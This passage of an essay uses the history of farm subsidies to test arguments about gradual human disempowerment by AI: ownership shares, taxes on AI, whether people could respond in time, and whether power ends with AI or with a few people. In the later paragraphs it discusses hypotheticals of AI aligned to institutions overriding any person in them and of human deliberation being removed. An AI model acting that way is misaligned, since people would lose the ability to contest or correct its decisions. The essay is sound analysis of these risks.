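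Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small share of the income forever. That is a large concession, because a small share of a vastly bigger economy could make everyone rich. But it is only about income, and people can live comfortably on payments they have no control over, as many Saudi citizens do.

Ownership would also protect mainly those who already own a lot. The critic agrees, expecting only a small fraction of people to have significant capital, and suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. The farm record gives this idea some support. Payments fixed in dollars lost much of their value to inflation because farmers had to fight for every increase, whereas a share in AI companies would grow with the companies' profits and need no annual vote. Governments could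 still abolish the scheme, but they would have to take away property, which is usually harder than letting a payment erode.

### Whether people could respond as problems appear

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them, whereas the danger of a coup may not be obvious until it is too late. It concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. In the discussion of the original paper, a commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning on a promise to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* goes further and suggests that voters shut out of a boom may be angry enough to prevent it.

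Governments responded quickly when farmers suffered sudden losses, as the United States did with emergency aid in 1998 and trade aid in 2018. Farmers did much worse against slow losses, such as inflation eroding their payments, which seldom caused a crisis that could get a minister to negotiate. Gradual disempowerment would by definition consist mostly of slow losses, so the record of emergency aid is less reassuring than it first appears.

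*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) argues that institutions attend to prominent problems of little consequence and neglect consequential ones that few people notice. It also argues that once AI systems allocate resources, institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it until people can no longer contest the result. The first claim fits what happened to farm payments, but the second goes well beyond the farm record, because farmers could always contest the result, even when they didn't bother to.

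*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to. Clawson holds that defending an existing farm programme is easier than winning a new one, which supports acting early. A tax that pays for something popular would have defenders from the start.

Waiting does less harm if people can undo the damage later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. American farmers had such means after 1996, including elections, sympathetic committees in Congress and a second party they could support. New Zealand's farmers have never regained their subsidies, but they can still vote, so a lasting loss of support does not show that people have no means of restoring their influence. By this test, people displaced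 by AI would be in serious danger if elections stopped changing policy, however large their payments were at the time.

The critics' other main claim is that power would end up with a few people instead of with AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions how the presidents and chief executives who control the leading AI systems could all lose power if those systems were aligned (reliably did what their operators wanted). These leaders could ask the AI for honest warnings, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that, if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

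Kulveit answered that the person formally in charge of a state or a large company often serves the institution more than they control it. An AI aligned with the institution might put its interests above those of any person in it. The critic then asked why the officials would not notice and change the AI's goals. Neither had a worked example to settle the question, and the farm record cannot provide one, because people ran every government that gave or withheld support.

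The two outcomes might not feel very different to most people. The critic accepts that states may stop putting ordinary citizens first once their labour has no economic value, leaving power with a small number of owners, executives and officials. Farm support is relevant to that danger because farmers had little economic weight and still got money from people with much more. But this happened in countries where the people who paid them also had to win elections.
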